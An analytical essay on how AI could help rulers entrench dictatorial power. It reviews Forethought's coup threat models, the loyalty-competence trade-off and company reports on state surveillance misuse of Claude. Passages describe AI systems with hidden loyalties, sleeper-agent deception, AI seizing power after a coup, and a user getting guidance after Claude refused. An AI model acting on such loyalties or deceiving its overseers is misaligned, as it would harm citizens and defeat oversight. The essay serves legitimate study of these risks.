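# How AI could help rulers entrench dictatorial power, and the part played by specialists

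## What rulers need specialists for, and what AI can now do of it

Entrenchment, in politics, means making a ruler's hold on power hard to reverse by elections, courts, rivals or revolt. Rulers who attempt it need specialists, people with trained skills. Analysts find opponents, psychologists profile them and work out how to pressure them, political advisers plan the ruler's moves, and engineers build the databases and camera networks that the others use. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing part of this work. How much that helps a ruler depends on what the specialists provided and whether they ever held him back.

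Rulers entrench their power in three settings. In an established dictatorship, the ruler has already subdued the courts and the press and is trying to stay in power. In what political scientists call backsliding, an elected leader dismantles checks on his own power. He starts from a weaker position than a dictator because judges can still strike down his decrees and voters can still remove him. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could assist seizures of power, gave Hungary as a recent example in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office seizes unlawful power. This differs from a military coup, in which officers take over abruptly from outside the government.

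The line between backsliding and an executive coup is blurred. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered an authoritarian state by 2020. The old legal order ended at some point in between, but nobody can name the day. The methods overlap too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI in authoritarian practice, treats such practices as occurring both inside and outside formal dictatorships, and reviews a long dispute over whether these rulers wreck institutions or use them. The setting matters a great deal for a specialist. An official who refuses an unlawful order in a backsliding democracy may lose her job but can still go to a court or a newspaper, while in an established dictatorship she may go to prison.

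### Why no ruler governs alone

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, starts from the fact that even a dictator relies on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a broad workforce for economic output. A ruler therefore needs the cooperation of many people who could refuse, delay, leak or defect.

Refusal is the rarest form of resistance among specialists, because the ruler can see it and punish it. Delay is safer. An analyst told to list protest organisers can ask for the order in writing, then for clearer criteria, then for another month. A clerk may leak the list to a journalist or warn the people on it. A specialist may defect to a rival and take his knowledge with him. As Forethought points out, officials also have discretion over how hard to pursue a case and how broadly to read an instruction, and the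 ruler sees little of this.

One reluctant official rarely stops anything, but many refusing at once can, and whether they refuse depends largely on what they expect of each other. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, whose thesis is that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. A government that everyone dislikes can survive for years if everyone expects the rest to obey, then fall quickly once that expectation breaks. The same logic plausibly applies to civil servants, for whom a colleague's public refusal is evidence that others share their doubts. Even governments backed by force can face this problem, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread.

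The need for cooperation also limits what a ruler can openly ask for. Davidson argues that leaders attempting an executive coup usually have to offer their supporters an ideology or a legal justification, because people who joined for a respectable reason may balk at a naked power grab. This constraint is loose, since plenty of officials comply out of belief, ambition or fear.

### The loyalty-competence trade-off

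Able subordinates are more useful to a ruler but also better placed to betray him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out this loyalty-competence trade-off in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits them with the first formal model of the problem in autocracies.

In the model, the ruler first picks an adviser whose ability he knows. Ability here means judging threats well. A plotter, who may be strong or weak, then seeks the adviser's help. The adviser judges how strong the plotter is and either stays loyal or joins. If he joins and the plot succeeds, the new ruler rewards him. If it fails, the old ruler punishes him, probably with death. The ruler needs an adviser who can tell a real conspiracy from idle talk, but the same skill lets the adviser see when he would gain from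 treason.

A simplified version of the model with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that a third of plots would succeed with the adviser's help, and that joining is worth the risk only when success is likelier than failure. An adviser with no insight sees a one-in-three chance of success in every plot and stays loyal. An adviser who judges plots correctly 60% of the time also stays loyal, because even when he thinks a plot would succeed, the chance that he is right is only 43%. For an adviser who judges correctly 80% of the time, that chance is 67%, so he joins. The tipping point is an accuracy of two thirds, and this ruler does best with an adviser just below it.

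On these assumptions, the tipping point equals one minus the share of plots that would succeed. A secure ruler, against whom only one plot in ten would succeed, can employ an adviser who is right almost nine times in ten. A ruler against whom four plots in ten would succeed has to settle for one who is right less than six times in ten, which is not much better than chance. So the fearful ruler, who most needs good advice, picks the less able adviser. Egorov and Sonin also explain why he cannot rely on rewards or threats to keep an adviser loyal. The adviser may doubt that the ruler will be willing to pay a promised reward later, and only a ruler who survives can punish a traitor.

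In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their model a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but poor for precise forecasts. Gehlbach, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, changes two of its assumptions by letting the ruler choose to have no right-hand man and by making the adviser himself the threat. Three patterns result. A ruler too incompetent to trust his chances in a power struggle appoints nobody, as in Uganda, where Idi Amin often served as his own defence minister. Stalin chose Molotov, who was no fool but was less able than Trotsky. Atatürk, very able himself, could risk appointing the very able İsmet İnönü. These cases illustrate the theory rather than test it, but they suggest that a ruler's own ability matters as well as his fear.

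The trade-off fits the intelligence chief and the senior adviser best. A database engineer can't bargain with a plotter over the succession, and the main risk is that he will leak information, stall or leave. Still, the model shows why AI might interest a ruler for reasons beyond cost. A system with an expert's skill and no stake in the succession would weaken the trade-off, if the ruler could be sure whom it obeyed.

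### The work, task by task

Most of the relevant systems are large language models, which produce and analyse text, and agents, which are language models equipped to search the web, write code and carry out a chain of steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises their progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast gains in the skills used in AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring them. A researcher at METR (2026) stressed in January that a time horizon measures the human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the model can run unattended.

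How much of a specialist's work AI can do for a ruler depends largely on whether anyone can check that the work has been done well. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose solutions a computer can verify, such as coding and mathematics. Training is much harder where success is vague or slow to appear, and models remain weaker there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Specialists do both kinds of task.

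AI's ability to find opponents can largely be checked, at least where finding them means putting a name to an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the identifying details and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, where an investigator might need hours. A skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues, so the change is in the price. Agencies used to reserve such effort for important targets, but they no longer need to when a search costs a few dollars.

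The test somewhat overstates the agent's ability. People who once published their real names are easier to find than people who are hiding, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and every target had a findable match. An agency searching accounts that mostly have no match in its files would get a larger share of wrong names. Even with the right names, somebody has to decide which opinions count as disloyal, and that changes with current politics. In China, where AI has replaced most manual censors, people still rule on the most complex political cases, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, a survey of AI in six autocracies.

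It is harder to assess how well AI can judge a person's motives and weaknesses. Psychological profiling means inferring someone's traits, fears or weaknesses from data to influence or pressure them. Lermen and colleagues treat it as well known that language models can infer personal attributes from forum posts. An analyst can check attributes such as occupation or home region against records, but records don't show what a person fears most or what would make him inform on a friend. A model can write fluently about both kinds of attribute, so fluency doesn't show whether a profile is right. For now, a ruler who wants to act on a guess about someone's fears or motives needs a person who can meet the target, or who knows people who have, and who notices when the profile is wrong.

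AI has displaced routine labour most plainly in shaping messages. The Insider notes that a convincing false news story in a foreign language once took professional translators and editors, while a language model now produces clean text in dozens of languages within minutes. Models can also vary the tone for different audiences. People still decide what to say and run the operation. A Chinese campaign against the Japanese prime minister, which OpenAI uncovered when a user asked ChatGPT for help, involved hundreds of employees as well as thousands of automated accounts. Volume is also a poor measure of success, because a message can reach millions of people and persuade almost none of them.

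Planning legal and political moves takes both text work and judgement. Language models can quickly search statutes for an unused emergency power or draft a decree that resembles earlier lawful ones, though a lawyer still has to catch the errors. Choosing when to act and guessing whether a constitutional court will give way take judgement. Forethought expects future systems to surpass human strategists at this, but wrote in April 2025 that the AI of the day was too limited to help significantly with a coup. Models have improved a great deal since. The closest recent evidence is from a different field. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now rate as "borderline above the bar" on such work, against "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If AI's political judgement improves in the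 same way, it will be able to do the work of a ruler's advisers sooner than METR's first result suggests. Advisers may be needed for longer to make deals, because a general who wants a ministry in return for his support will want the promise from someone who can keep it.

The best measurements are of building the systems, because AI companies study their own engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the company's November figures, which are uneven. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished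 models.

A security ministry would probably get less out of AI agents than OpenAI's researchers, who are about as well placed to use them as anyone. Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned an AI system called "Spider" to pick out activists from news coverage. The Insider reports that the contractor, which owed its state contracts to well-connected former officials, never produced a stable version, and that duty officers went on writing the daily summaries. That failure may reflect the contractor more than the technology. Even an agent that fails half its tasks is valuable to a team that can recognise the failures, so at present a ministry using agents would most likely need fewer engineers, but would still need some.

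There are three competing views on what this means for rulers. Forethought and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a ruler do without willing specialists. A second view is that the nearer danger comes from specialists who are already willing, because AI makes them far more productive. A third is that AI leaves a ruler's main problems unsolved, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, predicting that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The views differ on whether rulers lack people willing to serve, capacity for those who already do, or loyalty and true information, which AI may not supply.

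## The view that AI lets a ruler do without willing specialists

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the fullest statement of this view, Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They describe AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work that matters for seizing power, such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They also expect it to be plentiful. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working day and night. A head of state with such a workforce would have far less need to win over analysts, lawyers and officers.

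The argument depends on the claim that people's reluctance to follow unlawful or immoral orders has been a crucial check on power. If specialists have mostly complied with such orders, AI removes less of a check than the three researchers fear. They describe three ways AI could weaken this check. A leader could make an AI workforce openly loyal to himself, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that seem to serve the public, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

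### Open obedience to one leader

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group even when their instructions conflict with the law, the duties of office or anyone else's instructions. A ruler has to win and keep a human subordinate's loyalty through pay, promotion, ideology or fear. Developers could train this obedience into an AI system once, and every copy would have it.

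Replacing officials with AI removes people who could stall an order, soften it or tell a journalist. Forethought considers this especially worrying in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader use legal powers that governments often lack the staff to exercise. He could have AI inspectors enforce tax or licensing rules in full against his opponents and leave his friends alone. Each inspection might be lawful on its own, so a system that checked the legality of each instruction could allow the whole campaign.

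Davidson and his co-authors don't expect such obedience by default, because they expect strong pressure for AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and the authority to press for them. Specifying what a system should do instead of simply obeying is also hard, because laws, orders and ethical norms conflict. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may even disagree about what the law is. During a war or a pandemic, a government could also rush a system into use before fully testing it.

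Proponents of this view treat the armed forces as the most extreme case. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their help in a coup. If robots replaced soldiers, current law might allow somebody to program them simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Forethought notes that even a robot trained to obey the law might accept a technical loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

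### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to work for. It bypasses people, such as auditors, procurement officers and commanders, who would have rejected the system had they known about it.

In Forethought's account, the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him and has them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually an army buys AI systems that carry this loyalty. A president could benefit from such a scheme but could just as easily be its victim.

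When the report came out, researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Davidson and his co-authors thought the deception in these models was basic and easy to discover. Training it also took a lot of technical work, so it would have been very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expected both obstacles to weaken as AI took over the research, because fewer people would see how models were built.

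Exclusive access matters because AI would otherwise help a ruler's opponents too. An opposition party with an equally good AI legal adviser could spot a dangerous decree as quickly as the president's staff could draft it. A leader who has the best systems to himself faces slower opponents. He could also use AI for secret work on weapons or hacking that once took a large team, leaving fewer colleagues who might raise the alarm.

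Forethought expects access to the strongest AI to narrow. The number of leading developers may shrink because costs are rising, a company that automates its research could pull ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects. Inside each developer, a chief executive or senior official could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, citing security or productivity. The hardware is already concentrated in a few companies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these are large companies with many employees and customers, so this concentration is still far short of one person having exclusive access to the best AI.

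The three dangers could also reinforce each other. A leader with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems adopted. A system with a hidden loyalty could do its best work for the person it secretly serves and give everyone else slightly worse advice.

### A president replaces his officials

Forethought illustrates singular loyalty in government with an invented scenario. A popular president announces that he will deploy AI systems throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an instruction is legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he gives the officials' work to the AI systems. The courts, under pressure from him, allow the deployment in a controversial ruling.

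When officials resign on principle, they do what conscientious people should do, but the president is no worse off because he wanted to automate their posts anyway. In an ordinary bureaucracy, resignations hurt the president because the work stops and he has to find replacements, who may share the same doubts. Strikes would also lose force if AI could do the strikers' work. The three researchers also suggest that the ruler could eventually replace even the loyal supporters who had helped him.

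After that, they expect the president to be freer to use surveillance, censorship and propaganda and to target opponents, which could end in an executive coup. He never has to ask a large group of people to do something plainly illegal. The decisive step is the demand that his directives come first, which most people would see as a technical detail of a modernisation programme.

The president in this scenario still needs voters who like him, judges who give way and a company that will supply the systems on his terms. Leaders with popular support and pliant courts have dismantled checks on their power without any AI, as in Venezuela. So the scenario is more convincing about what happens after the courts yield than about why they yield. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, offer a partial explanation. They hypothesize that AI will strengthen the executive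 at the expense of the other branches unless policy counters it, and one trend they cite is greater reliance on emergency powers as AI-driven security threats move faster.

### How a smaller staff changes the risk of exposure

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of specialists might matter. Suppose a plot needs 50 specialists, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one exposes the plot is about 64%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five specialists, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%.

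The weak point is the assumption that specialists act independently. Specialists in the same ministry hear the same rumours, fear the same police and watch each other. Suppose instead that in nine situations out of ten fear silences everybody, and that in the tenth each specialist has a 20% chance of speaking out. The average for each person is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 exposes the plot is only about 10%, and with five specialists it is about 7%. Cutting the staff by nine tenths lowers the risk of exposure by only about a third, because that risk depends mostly on whether fear silences everybody.

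The number of people involved would still matter once the mood had turned against the ruler. In that tenth situation, about ten of the 50 would speak out on average, compared with one of the five, and a ruler can discredit or jail one person more easily than ten. He would also choose his five carefully. If he kept the most committed, and each had only a 0.5% chance of exposing him, the combined risk would be about 2.5%. However, the 45 he no longer needs know a good deal about the ministry, and some of them will be angry.

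In a military coup, one officer's silence can depend strongly on another's. Davidson told AXRP about a tactic from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, in which the plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Some have agreed and others have been vague, but nobody wants to object first, and the silence convinces the officers that the others have agreed. A calculation that assumed each officer decides independently would badly overstate the chance of resistance.

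Exposure may not stop a plot. In the presidential scenario, the plan is public from the first day. A leak helps only if a court, a legislature, the army or a crowd acts on it, and a small force can win while they hesitate. Forethought cites research finding that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Davidson applied this to AI when his interviewer suggested that a plotter would need nearly all the systems on his side. Davidson thought 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a confused constitutional crisis. An AI system designed to stand aside when the law is unclear would therefore favour whoever moves first. But a military system that takes sides has to decide which side is lawful, and many people would be reluctant to trust it with that decision.

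### Whether the power would last

Dictators usually lose power because people close to them remove them, crowds and strikes force them out, or they die. The argument is that AI could weaken all of these threats to their rule. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power as a three-step sequence in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with by far the best AI might meet only the first condition, while a junta that seized a country and collapsed within a year would fail the third.

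Two of their routes to entrenchment bear directly on specialists. Under the first, which they call unitary leadership, a ruler no longer needs a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, the people best placed to remove him. The second, human redundancy, affects everybody else, because automation could reduce a ruler's need for their labour, military service and cooperation. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way.

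Stead and Hobbs also argue that leadership has often changed because a leader died or a society's values shifted, but that values embedded in AI systems could outlast both. In the Forethought essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this idea as lock-in, which they define as civilisation entering, or being on course for, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is reasonably likely to happen this century, and at least as likely as extinction.

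The proposed mechanism depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Unlike a human guardian of a constitution, who ages, changes his mind and dies, an AGI could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not drifted. On this account, a ruler could keep his constitution in force indefinitely by having such a system enforce it.

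MacAskill and Assadi use this to explain why a short dictatorship might matter for a very long time. In their example, a dictator at first secures power for only ten years. He uses those years to find ways of staying for 20 more. AGI arrives within the 20, and he uses it to make his rule permanent. He doesn't need a plan for permanent rule at the outset, because he only has to stay in power long enough to reach the next stage.

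The example shows that lock-in is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Each stage can fail, and most dictators have rivals abroad as well as at home. MacAskill and Assadi describe a system of government lasting indefinitely under a "global hegemon", who has no foreign power left to challenge him. A national dictator would need AI good enough to hold off other countries with their own AI. Exact copying doesn't solve that problem, and a constitution that never changes might make it worse.

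Hadshar has since described a route that involves no coup, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In one of her scenarios, Americans go on voting, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. People have lost their economic leverage and no longer notice what is happening, so a later power grab meets little resistance. Specialists don't prevent this outcome, because nobody gives them an order that is obviously wrong.

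### How far the systems of late 2026 meet the assumptions

Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than that of April 2025, and that two also require governments and armies to use it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) still describes the work on people who use AI to seek power as "largely theoretical".

Some of the argument's premises already hold. AI labour is cheap and easy to multiply, as shown by the agent that unmasked forum users for a few dollars each. Developers also still use new models internally before releasing them, which gives a few companies a head start, though many of their employees share it.

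Other assumptions behind this view don't hold yet. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge the AI agents' results, so a chief executive who wanted to make a model secretly loyal to him would have to get it past his staff. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, and nobody has shown that AI surpasses the best human political strategists.

Governments are also adopting AI unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on agencies' own inventories, job data and interviews with federal technologists. Adoption has sped up in recent years, but a handful of large agencies account for most of the use, and bottlenecks remain. The US executive branch is still far from running on AI. These findings cover only one democracy, and a dictatorship with fewer procurement rules might move faster.

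So a ruler in late 2026 could plausibly manage with fewer specialists, but he would still need some. Proponents would answer that this need is shrinking quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* rates it "decently likely" that AI will replace human workers, and also that feedback loops will give some developers a large lead.

### Whether a ruler could trust the AI

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI has to trust systems whose workings he can't inspect. Whoever trains and maintains them could make them secretly loyal to himself or to one of the ruler's rivals. The ruler would then face the same trade-off between loyalty and competence with engineers that Egorov and Sonin described for advisers. He needs an engineer skilled enough to detect a hidden loyalty, but such an engineer could probably also create one.

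One reply is that the ruler only needs AI to be more reliable than the people it replaces. He can run an AI system through a thousand simulated coups to see what it would do, which he can't do with his interior minister. Such tests help against ordinary faults but much less against a deliberate secret loyalty, because Forethought expects that a system with such a loyalty could be built to pass them. Using exact copies doesn't solve this problem either, since confirming that a copy matches the original doesn't tell the ruler whom the original obeys.

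Davidson and his co-authors also suggest that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether his military systems were loyal enough to support a coup. That works only if he can trust the AI advising him too. Using several systems from rival developers to check each other would help, but it would also give more people a chance to discover his plans.

The objection applies most strongly to a cautious ruler who is considering handing over everything at once. It gives the public little protection from a reckless one. Forethought considers a leader who attempts a coup with AI that secretly pursues its own goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves. The country would have lost its freedom even though the leader was wrong to trust his AI.

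### Cooperation before automation

A ruler who wants to automate a ministry needs help from the people who work there. They know which records are wrong, which written procedures nobody follows and which cases need a second look. If they withhold that knowledge, the new system will make mistakes that only they could have predicted. The ruler therefore depends on his officials most while he is building the system that will replace them.

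Recent American experience suggests that dismissing people before AI can replace them can backfire. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* examines the 2025 job cuts that accompanied the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The number of federal technical jobs requiring AI skills had risen from none in 2016 to 318, about 9% of the total, in 2024. Many of the people in these jobs were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them much easier to dismiss. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 people, and some of those who left could have automated the work. In the presidential scenario, resignations clear the way for AI, but if they came too early, the president could have neither the officials nor a working replacement.

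The best reply is that officials may cooperate without knowing what they are helping to build. Forethought expects governments to automate for ordinary reasons, such as better services and lower costs, and armies to automate to keep up with rivals. An engineer who would never help to jail a journalist may gladly build a system that sorts case files faster. Years later, a new leader could use the same system against journalists by changing its instructions. The engineer's chance to refuse would have come at the start, when the work seemed unobjectionable.

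Somebody still has to change the instructions, though. If a company runs the system, its staff may notice the change, and its contract may forbid the new use. This is one reason Davidson and his co-authors want such terms in government contracts. A state that runs open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision, doesn't need a supplier's permission. It needs only a small technical staff, whom it can choose for their willingness to comply.

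## The view that the nearer danger is a willing specialist using AI

On this view, the danger to worry about first is a ruler's willing officials and contractors using AI. Today's models let a few such people do work that used to take a department, so the ruler doesn't have to wait for AI that can run a ministry. People still choose the targets and act on the results. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that governments were "automating parts of the job". He thinks this makes spying cheaper without fundamentally changing whom they spy on.

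A hypothetical example shows why needing fewer people could matter so much. Suppose a country has 300 engineers who could build a phone-interception system, and 2% of them, or six, would knowingly build one that bypassed the courts. If the job takes 30 engineers, the ruler has to recruit 24 more by hiding the purpose, paying extra or making threats, and any of them may refuse later. If AI lets one engineer do the job, the ruler needs only one of the six, and the other 294 cannot stop the project by refusing to work on it.

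Like Forethought's argument, this one is weaker where rulers could always find enough volunteers, though AI would still save them time and money.

### Replacement and multiplication

AI replaces specialists when a ruler gets the same work from fewer of them, or no longer has to hire anyone with a particular skill. It can also multiply the output of the same staff. The same gain in productivity can lead to either result. If a ministry's 20 analysts together write 200 files a month and AI makes each of them ten times as productive, the ministry could keep two analysts and still get 200 files, or keep all 20 and get 2,000.

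If AI lets each analyst in an office of 20 be responsible for 100 files a month instead of ten, the office can handle the same number of files with two analysts, leaving fewer people who know what it does and could expose it. It can also keep all 20 and open ten times as many files, with no more people knowing than before. Either way, each analyst has less time to notice that a file is wrong or that its subject is harmless.

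The most detailed evidence on whether AI is replacing specialists or multiplying what they can do comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious use of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July, and several influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) add cases from China. Anthropic leans towards replacement, writing that AI now serves "in place of an engineering workforce". Klein's remark about parts of the job fits multiplication better, and the cases include both.

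### Engineers

The clearest example of replacement is in Mali, which Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) describes as junta-led. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. An AI model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer submits. The platform can also recognise a voice across SIM cards and match people to the national biometric registry.

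Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement, and officers can obtain a dossier without showing any legal authority. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a dossier obtained this way could lead to the detention or abduction of the person it describes.

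Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". In a conventional team, several engineers would have seen that the dossiers needed no warrant, and any of them could have objected or told a journalist. They might all have kept quiet, but the ruler didn't have to rely on that. The consultant still needed access to three phone networks and several state registries, which AI couldn't supply. Somebody in authority presumably had to grant it, so more than one person probably knows the secret.

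Claude helped design the software but didn't analyse the intercepted data. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own premises with local AI models. Banning the consultant's account stopped further design work, but Anthropic couldn't switch off the finished platform. An agency that needs an AI company only while building a system is subject to that company's rules for only a short time.

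Anthropic gives no measure of how reliably the platform works, so it is hard to know how well Claude substituted for a team. Russia's "Spider" contractor had far better political connections but never delivered a stable system. If one consultant has delivered a dependable platform for a whole country, AI has changed what a poor state can build.

In Iran, AI filled gaps inside a larger organisation. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering. Among other tools, the unit built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested the identities of social media users. The other unit built a web interface for Arman, a central case-management system that both units used. A person's file in Arman has a tab marked "action"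 and records the person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

Without Claude, a provincial unit with no programmers might have had to request software from the capital and wait for it. Claude did the programmers' work, but the officers who used the tools were already doing surveillance. The officers' higher output probably matters more to the people they watch than the absence of programmers does.

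### Analysts

Anthropic's strongest claim about staff cuts is that a Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state calls an "evil cult".

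One operator ran four lines of this work at once. The operator gave Claude sources in several languages and had it fill in Chinese-language templates. Each template asked for the target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and a *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handle", which officials could use as leverage. An office would normally divide these jobs among translators, researchers and report writers.

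Anthropic doesn't give the size of the earlier teams or explain what happened to the analysts. AI may have replaced them, or they may have moved to other targets, which would let the state watch more people with the same staff. It is also hard to judge the quality of the work from the monthly total. One person checking 3,000 files in a 160-hour working month would have about three minutes for each, which is enough to notice a missing birth date but not to identify a false allegation.

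Anthropic found three linked operations in which other Chinese users were doing what the authorities call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit automated its monitoring of online opinion, including queries to a government surveillance database and daily reports to supervisors. After Claude had refused an earlier request, a police academy student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive summons, close monitoring, or stopping somebody from delivering a petition. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad.

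The bureau's work also included transnational repression, in which a state monitors, intimidates or punishes critics living abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. A human analyst could have found these details in public announcements, but with AI the bureau could search for them daily and cover many more events.

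The bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for this work. Without one, an office depends on the one colleague who is good with the software, and that colleague can leave. The manual lets an official with little analytical training produce a briefing that at least looks professional. The bureau gets more out of its existing staff, which is multiplication, and depends less on any one of them, which is a little replacement.

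The gain can also be modest. Anthropic describes another Chinese user, probably a contractor with government clients, who automated a daily briefing on foreign news. Claude scored articles by political sensitivity and rewrote them in official terminology, for example changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". The process handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles a day. One person could read that many in a morning, so Claude probably saved the contractor one or two salaries.

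The volume was much larger in Iran, where the unit that built the Arman interface analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Reading them all at ten seconds a tweet would take one person about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. Few agencies would have assigned an analyst to that. Ordinary software could already map who replies to whom, so much of Claude's contribution may have been building the analysis quickly and judging which posts expressed opposition.

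This unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and provincial offices, which claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It had plenty of willing staff, and AI multiplied what they could do by letting them examine material they would otherwise have ignored. Anthropic doesn't report whether the 39 accounts belonged to influential opponents or to people who merely complained a lot.

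### Psychologists

The most detailed case of psychological profiling concerns Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Some Uyghur fighters had joined Syria's new army, and a Chinese user wanted informants with access to their units. The user collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to turn them into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. The user then offered some people in Syria money for information, according to Anthropic.

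The user, who didn't speak Arabic, single-handedly kept the campaign going for several days with Claude's help. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies during the conversation and played an expert consultant who checked whether the wording suited the target's psychology. An intelligence service would once have needed a linguist, a regional specialist and someone experienced in recruiting informants. AI clearly replaced the linguist, but it's harder to tell whether it replaced the recruiter, because Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform.

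This case suggests that an operator can partly check a profile without meeting the target. An operator who can converse fluently with the target can test a guess and change approach according to the answer. The target can still lie, and may be reporting the whole exchange to his commander.

The user also identified people who had relatives still living in Xinjiang. This takes no psychological insight, and neither does coercing those people by threatening their relatives. The information is useful only to someone who can get China's domestic security forces to act on it.

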